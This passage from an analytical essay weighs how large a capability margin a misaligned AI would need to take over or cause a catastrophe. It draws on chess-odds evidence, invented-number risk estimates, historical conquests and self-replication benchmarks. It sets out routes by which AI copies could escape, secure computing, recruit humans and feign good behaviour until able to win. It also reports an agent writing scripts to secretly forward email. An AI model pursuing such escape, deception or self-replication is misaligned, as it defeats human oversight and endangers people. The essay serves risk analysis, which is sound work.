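Critics of the fast games think they show very little. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that people make too many silly errors at that speed. Kaufman accepted that Leela's ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games, but told Whittington that some humans had lost by accumulating small errors. Graham Laight, another participant, later argued that with good play a human would always win at such odds, so the program can't even draw unless the human blunders. In Jerusalem, no human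 won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Laight is probably right in principle, but few people play that accurately.

An earlier prediction suggests that these exchange rates are hard to guess in advance. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an EA Forum post, took AlphaZero's rating as about 3,500 and a pawn as worth about 200 points. It estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, and that a grandmaster should beat it easily. By the end of 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a human needed nearly the strength of an international master, around 2,400, to break even in fast games when the program started without its queen. A strong grandmaster would still be the favourite, so the post was right about which side would have the advantage, but its estimate of the program's strength was hundreds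 of points too low for games at that speed.

A handicap is also worth more to a stronger player. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, a large stock of resources gives little protection to a side that doesn't know how to use it.

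Evidence from chess transfers poorly to a contest between an AI system and civilisation. Chess players see the whole board, and they cannot add pieces, recruit their opponent's pieces, invent new weapons or delay the game until they are stronger. titotal acknowledges that secret information, new technology and betrayal tend to favour the more intelligent side. One commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that a smarter but poorer side would make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret, so stories in which it goes to war while still weak are implausible.

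Some differences from chess favour the defending side. Its advantage in resources could be far greater than an extra queen, especially if people discover the system early, while it still depends on them for electricity and hardware. A chess program can play on with only its king and two pawns, but a misaligned system stops running if its servers lose power. The defending side may also have help from its own AI systems, which the rules of these chess matches forbid.

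The comparison supports two fairly modest conclusions. Against a given opponent with a given amount of time, there are handicaps that skill doesn't overcome. People estimated some of those handicaps by watching programs that weren't designed to play at a disadvantage, and their estimates were too low. We can't infer from either finding how many rating points an army or a power grid is worth.

### Repeated attempts

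Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If titotal had a 2% chance of winning each of his rook-odds games, he had about a 64% chance of winning at least once in 50 games. Misaligned systems might also get several attempts, either because one system survives its failures or because many systems try separately.

If ten independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. With 35 attempts, that chance passes 50%.

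Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all ten attempts rely on the same undiscovered flaw in a widely used operating system, and there is a 2% chance that the flaw exists. All ten succeed if it exists and fail otherwise. Because the attempts are fully correlated, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 2%.

Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world's defences are weak, in which case each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and that attempts never work otherwise. A single attempt again has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is now about 9%, because repetition helps only if the defences are weak. Ten copies of one model that attack the same kind of target in the same way should be closer to the correlated case than ten different systems with different plans.

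A failed attempt can also change the chances of later ones, since defenders may fix the weaknesses it exposed. A chess player can lose 49 games and still play another, but people who permanently lost control of their future would not get a second chance.

### A worked estimate with invented numbers

The probability of catastrophe depends on both the success curve and how likely the system is to make an attempt. The estimate below combines the two, assuming that somebody has deployed a misaligned system. **All the numbers are invented** to show how the parts interact.

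This example divides misaligned systems into three groups: those behind the defending side, those near parity with it, and those far ahead. It sets the probability that an attempt succeeds at 0.001, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. On the chess curve, these correspond to margins of about −1,200, −380 and +380, so "near parity" here means somewhat behind. It sets the probability of an attempt at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, on the assumption that a system that expects to lose has more reason to wait. Each group also has a weight, which is the probability that a deployed misaligned system belongs to it. The weights depend on how quickly AI systems improve compared with the defences around them. The table uses weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for a world of mostly weak systems, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for a world with many strong ones.

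| Position | Attempt | Success given attempt | Attempt × success | Contribution, mostly weak systems | Contribution, many strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 0.00006 |
| Near parity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.009 |
| Far ahead | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.036 | 0.288 |
| Total | | | | 0.044 | 0.297 |

The chance of takeover is about 4% in the first world and about 30% in the second. The difference comes entirely from how likely each margin is, because a system at a given margin is equally dangerous in both worlds.

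Far-ahead systems make up only 5% of the systems in the first world but account for more than four-fifths of its risk, and for about 97% of the risk in the second. Errors in estimating the weak systems' chance of success matter little. If that chance were ten times higher, the first world's total risk would rise from 4.4% to 4.5%, whereas it would rise to 8% if another 5% of systems were far ahead instead of behind.

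That term doesn't always dominate, though. If only 1% of systems were far ahead, those near parity would contribute slightly more. Repeated attempts could have the same effect. With ten independent attempts instead of one, the chance of success near parity would rise from 10% to 65%, which would raise that group's contribution in the first world from 0.75% to about 4.9%. The far-ahead systems could add only about 4%, because they had little room to improve.

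Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance of success gives too low an answer, because the systems most likely to try are also the most likely to succeed. In the first world, those averages are 25.5% and about 7%, which multiply to 1.8%, less than half the correct answer.

For the same reason, a record of attempts could be misleading. More than half of the attempts in the first world come from systems that are behind, and about 83% of all attempts fail. Someone who watched a few attempts would probably see only failures by weak systems, which contribute almost nothing to the risk.

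### Why risk rises with capability

Estimates that people actually believe are harder to find. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives rough guesses for three levels of capability. It puts the risk at 0.25% for AI systems that make AI research and development three times as fast, about 5% for a tenfold speed-up, and 25% for systems just capable enough to automate the research fully. Each figure means that the total expected harm is about as bad as that chance of AI takeover, assuming the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Redwood calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems.

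These figures include the chance that the system is misaligned, so they can't be compared directly with the 4% and 30% above. If a system that gives a tenfold speed-up had a 20% chance of being misaligned (another invented number), an overall risk of 5% would mean a 25% risk given misalignment.

How steeply the risk rises is more informative than its level at any given speed-up. Going from a threefold to a tenfold speed-up multiplies the risk by 20. Redwood thinks capability raises the risk in three ways whose effects multiply, so a success curve doesn't have to be that steep by itself, though it could be. If the chance of misalignment, the opportunities for harm and the chance of exploiting them each doubled, the risk would be eight times as high.

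One of these is that more capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone noticing or correcting it. Redwood's main reason is that they can probably do more reasoning that people cannot read. It expects such misalignment to become plausible, with a chance above 5%, well before the overall risk passes 3%. But if developers can still follow what their systems are thinking, serious misalignment might become plausible only at a very high level of capability.

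More capable systems will also get more work and more freedom. Developers now limit AI systems' permissions and check their output when mistakes would be serious, mostly because the systems aren't good enough to justify more freedom. Redwood expects that once they are good enough, companies will run them autonomously and in very large numbers because doing so will be very productive. The developer itself would then add to the margin by giving the system resources and access that it would otherwise have had to take.

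Finally, more capable systems are better at using the openings they have. Redwood separately considers what a system can do while its developer is using it as intended, such as quietly weakening computer security or spoiling safety research; its chance of escaping the developer's control; and its chance of taking over once it has escaped. Each of these has its own margin. A company's precautions can make escape harder, but even a system that escaped easily from a reckless company would still have to outcompete humanity to gain lasting power.

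## How large a margin would be enough

A system that escaped its developer would still have to overcome everyone else, and people disagree about how much more capable it would need to be. Some writers think a large enough lead makes takeover almost certain. Others think systems no smarter than people could take over if there were enough of them, or if they found the right allies.

### The argument from a large lead

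Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system far ahead of everyone else could dictate the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think nobody can say in advance how a superintelligent system would win, just as a novice can't say which moves a chess champion will play, but that anybody can predict the winner. The reasoning in both books comes down to four premises:

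1. The system can out-plan the whole defending side.
2. Planning ability decides conflicts of this kind.
3. Many routes lead to takeover, so blocking some of them fails.
4. The system has no opponent of equal ability.

If all four premises are true, a takeover attempt is very likely to succeed. The argument needs all four to show that a large lead in *thinking* produces a large capability margin for takeover. If it assumed a huge margin for takeover, success would follow by definition.

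### Out-planning everyone at once

An AI system could be far cleverer than any living person and still plan less well than the institutions it had to defeat. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the intelligence of individuals hasn't held humanity back since people developed language. On their account, Newton needn't have been smarter than Archimedes to achieve more, because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. A group of people with computers and the internet can beat any individual at almost any intellectual task.

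Barak and Edelman also expect those institutions to have a lot of help from AI. They distinguish short-term systems, which produce work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term systems, which devise strategies whose results take years to appear. They think the contest that matters is between a long-term AI system and people who have short-term AI systems. They compare it to a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. People would lose control only if somebody built a powerful system with long-term goals and such systems were so much more useful than short-term ones that anyone without them fell badly behind.

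This only works if the short-term systems are reliable helpers. Barak and Edelman think they would be, because a system trained on short tasks has no reason to develop plans that span many of them. Their example is the language model GPT-3, which learned by predicting one word at a time. When it writes a long text, it could repeat "blah" from the start, which would make its first few predictions bad but its later words very easy to predict. It doesn't, because its training never rewarded it for a whole text. Critics answer that a system with long-term goals could do well on every short task in training because that served its goals, and behave differently afterwards. Defenders also have to tell their systems what to do, and "stop anyone from misusing this laboratory" is much harder to specify than "make this program pass these tests".

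We know of no limit that would prevent an AI system from planning better than human institutions do, so the premise is probably true of *some* possible system. But it requires a lead over governments, companies and their software working together, and a test of one system against one expert can't show whether the system has that lead.

### Whether planning decides the outcome

Barak and Edelman's main objection is that the world becomes unpredictable too quickly for long-term plans to be of much use. They give the example of weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model is far better than a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same pattern in predictions about companies and countries, whose futures depend on large numbers of other people. A government planning a trade war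 can't check every possible response, as a chess program can before it sacrifices its queen.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet earned only a third as much as those executives. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

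This is fairly weak evidence about AI systems. The scores cover only the range of human ability, and a relationship that is flat within that range may not stay flat far outside it. Companies also choose executives for their connections, their reputation and the trust they inspire, which an army test doesn't measure. Barak and Edelman reply that executives are so well paid that companies would hire cleverer ones if cleverness helped much. That may be right, but it concerns small differences between people who all think at about the same speed and can't copy themselves.

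Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people owe their power mostly to technology. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, where AI far outperforms humans, because chance limits how well anyone can do at many of them. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

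These predictions are useful because people can test them. But a misaligned system might not need either skill at a superhuman level. It could pay people well for ordinary work, which would be in their interest as far as they could tell. It also wouldn't need to forecast an election if it could make itself useful to both candidates.

Three other replies apply to all of these objections. One is that a small advantage in forecasting can matter a great deal. In June 1944, the Allies only needed to forecast the weather about a day further ahead than the Germans. Allied forecasters expected a short break in the bad weather over the English Channel and German forecasters did not, so several German commanders were away from their posts when the Allies landed in Normandy.

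Good long-term plans also often don't depend on detailed predictions. Money, computing power, allies and better technology are useful in almost any future, so someone can spend ten years acquiring them without needing to know what the tenth year will be like.

In the remaining reply, a reader of Barak and Edelman objected that an AI system needs to find only one deep strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. This objection shifts the burden of proof too far, since one can say the same about any feared outcome. But it does show that returns can diminish on average and still include a few very large exceptions.

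Part of Barak and Edelman's case is also out of date. They wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding results) had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to remain difficult to train on, because the system would rarely reach a reward. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, about 13% of 100-step attempts succeed, but only 0.004% of 500-step attempts do. Since then, systems have become much better at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a system can complete half the time. Its figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, was under four minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is still far short of the years that Barak and Edelman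 mean by "long-term", so this progress weakens their view of training more than their view of prediction.

The premise that planning decides these conflicts is therefore too strong. It is more plausible that a side that wins nearly all the short contests, such as breaking into networks, designing equipment and making money, will probably win the long one even if nobody can plan ten years ahead. Barak and Edelman could accept this, but they would add that people will have short-term AI systems too, so neither side will win nearly all the short contests.

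### Many routes, and what they share

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists seven routes by which someone with very advanced AI might dominate the world: a first strike that destroys the other side's nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and control of industry. It adds an eighth category for routes nobody has thought of yet.

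Many routes, like many attempts, help an attacker most when they are independent. If defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each of eight independent routes, the chance that they block all of them is 0.95^8, or about 66%, so there is a 34% chance that at least one is open. But if every route also depends on the same early step, and defenders have a 95% chance of blocking that step, the chance that any route works is at most 5%, however many there are.

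Every route has at least one step in common, because a misaligned system always has to keep its computers running. Pimpale's distinction between public and covert capabilities suggests that most routes also need secrecy. A country can announce that it has nuclear weapons and still benefit from them, but a hidden drone swarm is useful only while the authorities don't know about it. A misaligned system would have mostly covert capabilities at first, so defenders who were good at detecting hidden activity could block several routes at once without knowing which one the system had chosen.

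Pimpale also doubts that the routes would be as hard to foresee as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. He expects early superintelligent systems to develop the easiest technologies first, mostly ones that people already expect within 20 to 50 years. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, because he knew how much energy radioactive materials contain. Building a new weapon can also take electricity, materials and physical experiments, which thinking can't replace. But Wells got the mechanism wrong, and people who know roughly what kind of weapon is coming may not know how to stop it. The premise seems right for a system that has already secured its hardware and its secrecy, but much weaker for one that hasn't.

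The last premise, that no equal opponent exists, is largely a claim about other AI systems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. As a guest, LeCun gave several reasons for thinking that people can manage the risk, including that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative systems the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

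They compared him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More generally, Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mostly over forecasts and what causes what. Most premises of the argument from a large lead describe systems that don't exist yet, so this finding helps to explain why the argument persuades some people immediately and others not at all.

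Edelman, one of its critics, wrote in a comment as benedelman that coordination and mutually assured destruction could stop a misaligned system as long as it wasn't significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. He thinks such a lead is unlikely, but he doesn't claim it would be harmless.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that AI systems with roughly human skills want to work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could.

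His main argument is a calculation. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated how much computing such a system might need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

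10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computing power used to train the AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them.

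Today's hardware would support far fewer copies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest data centre in operation at about 946 megawatts. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do nearly 10^15 operations per second and uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A data centre of that size could power about 680,000 of them. Running at a third of their top speed, a realistic rate, they could support about 2.3 million copies at once and would need about 140 years to perform 10^30 operations.

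This estimate is rough. Newer chips do more per watt, and nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system would need, so the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate suggests that Karnofsky's 300 million copies would require a future with much more hardware, which is what he intended, since he was imagining 2036. If human-level systems came sooner, the first population in a single data centre might be closer in size to the US armed forces than to the US population. Since the copies wouldn't sleep or take holidays, 2.3 million of them would work as many hours as about 10 million full-time workers.

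Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off their computers, so he describes how the systems might get an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely. They could recruit people through persuasion, threats or honest offers of a share in the result, and have those recruits rent servers and buy property in their own names. They could take over a company's servers and send its managers false reports of useful work. If armed forces already used AI to operate many of their drones, the systems might be able to defend a piece of territory. Karnofsky thinks they would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning together, as people planning a revolution often do.

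Running fewer AI systems wouldn't necessarily be safer. If governments allowed human-level AI on only a tiny fraction of the world's computers, any system that escaped would find an enormous amount of computing power that no other AI was using. Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky quotes, compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. The escaped system could make a few copies of itself, earn money through human partners and rent more machines, and to outsiders this might look like an ordinary investment firm.

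The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the copies all act together. Edelman asked why an AI system without superhuman planning would be more likely to take over the world than an ambitious group of people with AI tools. Plenty of such groups exist, and none rules the world. Karnofsky would have to answer that no human group has ever had millions of skilled members who all want the same thing and already work inside its opponents' companies and armies. That would be a real difference if it were true, but the numbers would count for much less if half the copies worked for the defending side. Karnofsky himself says that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

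The whole group of copies might have a very large advantage even though each copy has little or no advantage over a skilled person. It is therefore misleading to describe this as a case in which a small margin is enough, as people sometimes do.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

When Katja Grace's reading group discussed *Superintelligence* in 2014, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano added that a team whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another member replied that the team needn't out-produce everyone, since it could steal what others made or concentrate on controlling a few armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the assets of such a dominant firm.

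Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, challenges the assumption behind such estimates, which is that a conqueror needs more strength than everybody else combined. He describes three small European forces that conquered much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, lost many of his men in an uprising and fled. In 1521 he came back with a much bigger army and captured the city.
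- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and just as a civil war was ending. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for months before killing him. Spanish control wasn't complete until 1572.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. In several battles, his opponents had more cannons than he did.

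Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology, but not so much better that it explains their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. For example, they knew when they could break a promise, and their opponents often misjudged what they would dare to do. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning that are only somewhat better than its opponents', and that a small AI takeover is less implausible than people often think.

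Many readers replied that disease was the main cause of the conquerors' success. Smallpox and other European diseases killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a discussion of the post, he explained that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. Disease also played no part in Afonso's conquests. But it clearly helped Pizarro, who arrived in an empire that plague and civil war had already weakened. An epidemic can also do damage out of proportion to the number of deaths if it kills the people who give orders.

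Kokotajlo may also understate the technological gap in the Americas, where the Spaniards' opponents had no horses, steel or guns. But he points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times.

The objection about allies is harder to answer. For the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so allies made up roughly 99% of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000, so by then the two sides were about the same size. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* drew on the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to point out that local peoples were often enemies already and sought allies against one another. On this view, the Spaniards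 joined a war that many Mexicans wanted to fight, and afterwards governed for years through existing local rulers and taxes.

Kokotajlo accepts the facts about allies and thinks they support his argument. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. A misaligned system could do the same. The war might be between two groups of humans rather than between robots and humans, and the group with AI advisers might find after winning that the advisers were in charge.

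That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system must be stronger than the whole world on its first day. But the cases show only that a weak side can sometimes become strong before the decisive battle, if the other side is divided and doesn't recognise the danger, not that it can win while still weak. Cortés's capability margin was very low when he landed and much higher by the time he won.

The cases are also little evidence of how often this works. Kokotajlo says that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also notes that no other empires there were as large as the Aztecs' and the Incas', so those expeditions didn't fail at the same task. With so few attempts, all from one region and period, we can conclude little more than that such conquests are occasionally possible. Each conqueror also faced people who knew almost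 nothing about him, whereas people resisting a misaligned AI system can at least read about both conquests. The Incas apparently hadn't heard what Cortés had done in Mexico a decade earlier, while Pizarro probably learned from it.

### Enough to cause a catastrophe, too little to rule

These arguments all concern takeover, but a system could do terrible damage without being able to take over. Sotala's *major strategic advantage* covers this case. It is an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he takes to mean serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least 10 million deaths.

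The early years of the atomic bomb show that the power to kill millions of people can fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage. For several years after 1945, only the United States had atomic weapons and a practical way to deliver them, and some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. A member of Katja Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. Nobody doubted that the bombs could have killed millions of people, but the two members disagreed about whether they could have won world domination.

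Ruling takes a larger margin because the ruler has to survive what comes next. Pimpale notes that an attacker facing nuclear powers must first defeat mutually assured destruction, either by making their leaders unable or unwilling to retaliate, by destroying their means of retaliating, or by being in a position where retaliation wouldn't matter to it. He defines a decisive strategic advantage more precisely as the ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own, together with a plausible willingness to use that ability. Someone with this advantage wouldn't need to govern anybody's daily life, but would have to keep every possible rival in check indefinitely.

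An attacker's options also depend on what it needs afterwards. Pimpale gives the example of a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democratic government would not. A misaligned system that still relied on people to run power stations and make chips would first need robots or surviving workers to replace them, which makes the plan much harder. A system that misjudged its dependence on people, or didn't mind being destroyed, could attack with far less capability.

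Each defence raises only some of these requirements. Quick detection of outbreaks and good stocks of vaccines and masks would make it harder to kill millions of people with a disease, but would do little to stop a system from quietly buying companies. Strict checks on who rents computing power would make it harder for a system to run many copies of itself, but wouldn't help much if it already had access to a dangerous laboratory. Barak and Edelman favour software with a mathematical proof of security, partly because it would also keep out human attackers. If short-term AI systems made such proofs easy to produce, a misaligned system would need to be much better at hacking to do what an ordinary criminal can do now.

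The skill and resources an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe therefore depend on the type of catastrophe and on the world's defences against it. In a world that had secure networks and several nuclear powers but had neglected its defences against disease, a system with no real chance of ruling the world might still be able to kill tens of millions of people.

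## The case that early misaligned systems are too weak to win

Someone can accept that a vastly superior AI system could take over and still not worry much about the ones that exist now. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Misalignment will appear first in systems whose capability margin for takeover is negative.
2. Systems with a negative margin do not win.
3. So if somebody deploys a misaligned system today, or soon, takeover is an unlikely result.

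Suppose a company's coding assistant acquires a goal of its own and copies itself onto a rented server. The copy tries a few scams to pay the monthly rent, but a bank freezes the account and the hosting company deletes the server.

The second step is slightly too strong. On the chess rating scale, a side 400 points behind still wins about one game in eleven. The argument therefore holds only if early systems are far behind and don't get many independent attempts.

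Even if capability rises gradually and all early systems are weak, whether the first misaligned systems will be weak depends on what kind of misalignment people mean. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI suspected a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. Such a fault is very different from a lasting desire for power. Redwood Research expects serious hidden misalignment to become more likely as systems become more capable. If that is right, the first system that wants to take over may be neither early nor weak, and its strength can't be inferred from the faults found so far.

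### Who makes the argument

The most authoritative support for this case covers only current systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It found that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experts agree less about the future. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*.

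"Loss of control" can mean much less than takeover. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks such events are already happening, and cites the agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. His view doesn't have to conflict with that of Bengio's group, because an AI system can be out of its developer's control for a few days and still have no chance of taking over.

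Some security specialists doubted that a rogue AI model could survive for long on its own, because the files are too large to move easily and the model would struggle to find enough computing power. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was dismissive of experiments on this question that the AI company Anthropic published in October. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him as finding "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in them.

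A related argument is that AI systems would need time to turn ability into power. In Karnofsky's scenario, set around 2036, an enormous number of human-level systems turn on the people who run them. A manager who suddenly had a million capable new workers would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop them from getting in one another's way. New products need prototypes, factories and regulators' approval, and a new drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. If the first developer's head start lasts between six months and two years, rivals will have similar systems before most of that work is finished.

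These doubts apply less to software, which needs no factory, and less to research that splits easily into parts. Rivalry between countries could also help the AI systems. A government that feared sabotage might put its AI research in a fortified site with its own power supply. A misaligned system there would have the safe headquarters that Karnofsky imagined, without having to fight for it. The delays make hundreds of millions of copies look less useful in their first year, but a takeover might not need that many.

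### What the tests have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can copy themselves without help, a skill an escaped system would probably need. Its RepliBench benchmark includes tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

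The Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a system in the real world would have to complete several in a row without anybody noticing. The models were also weakest at the last steps. They were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

A model that must complete every stage of the process can be much less likely to succeed overall than at any single stage. Suppose there are four independent stages and the model has a 60% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. If its chances are instead 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average is still 60%, but its chance of completing all four falls to about 9%.

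The same arithmetic is less comforting when the model improves. With a 90% chance at each stage, it has a 66% chance of completing the sequence. Retries also matter, since a model with a 60% chance at each stage and two tries at each has about a 50% chance overall, provided that the first failure doesn't alert anyone. RepliBench doesn't measure how often a failure would alert someone, because it leaves out the people who would be trying to stop the model. The AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in practice, or that it would try without being asked.

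Anthropic's experiments are a year more recent and test more of the sequence. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. Models that are small by current standards, with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be able to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

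This answers part of the objection about computing power, because the model wouldn't need a data centre. But The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the researchers had removed some of the security measures a real attacker would meet, and that they did not show a model could spread through commercial data centres. Parts of the process could also take days on such weak hardware. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility was worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Networks of hijacked devices are also an old problem, and *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems.

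Both sets of tests concern survival outside a developer's control. Neither measures whether a system that survived could then defeat armies and governments, and no contained test could measure that directly. Current systems struggle with survival, which is easier than taking over, so people infer that they can't take over either.

The inference that a system can't take over because it can't copy itself is sound only if a takeover would require that ability. A system that can't copy itself onto a stranger's computer might not need to, because its owners may already be running thousands of copies and giving them passwords. Poor scores on RepliBench, which tests self-replication, are therefore good evidence against takeover by an escaped system but rather weak evidence against takeover by one that people trust.

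ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, reports METR's estimate, based on internal company data, that AI assistance now makes models improve about twice as fast as before. As a rough check on the overall risk, this can be compared with the threefold speed-up for which Redwood guessed a risk of 0.25%, though the two speed-ups may not measure quite the same thing. If one in twenty systems at the threefold level were seriously misaligned (an invented number), Redwood's figure would mean a 5% risk given misalignment. A 5% chance is still unlikely, but it is a larger risk than most people would accept to board an aeroplane.

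### The safety argument from inability

Developers can turn the same reasoning into a case for releasing a system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe to use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long asked for them. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument for building one for an AI system. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, the developer may argue that existing controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The fourth kind relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

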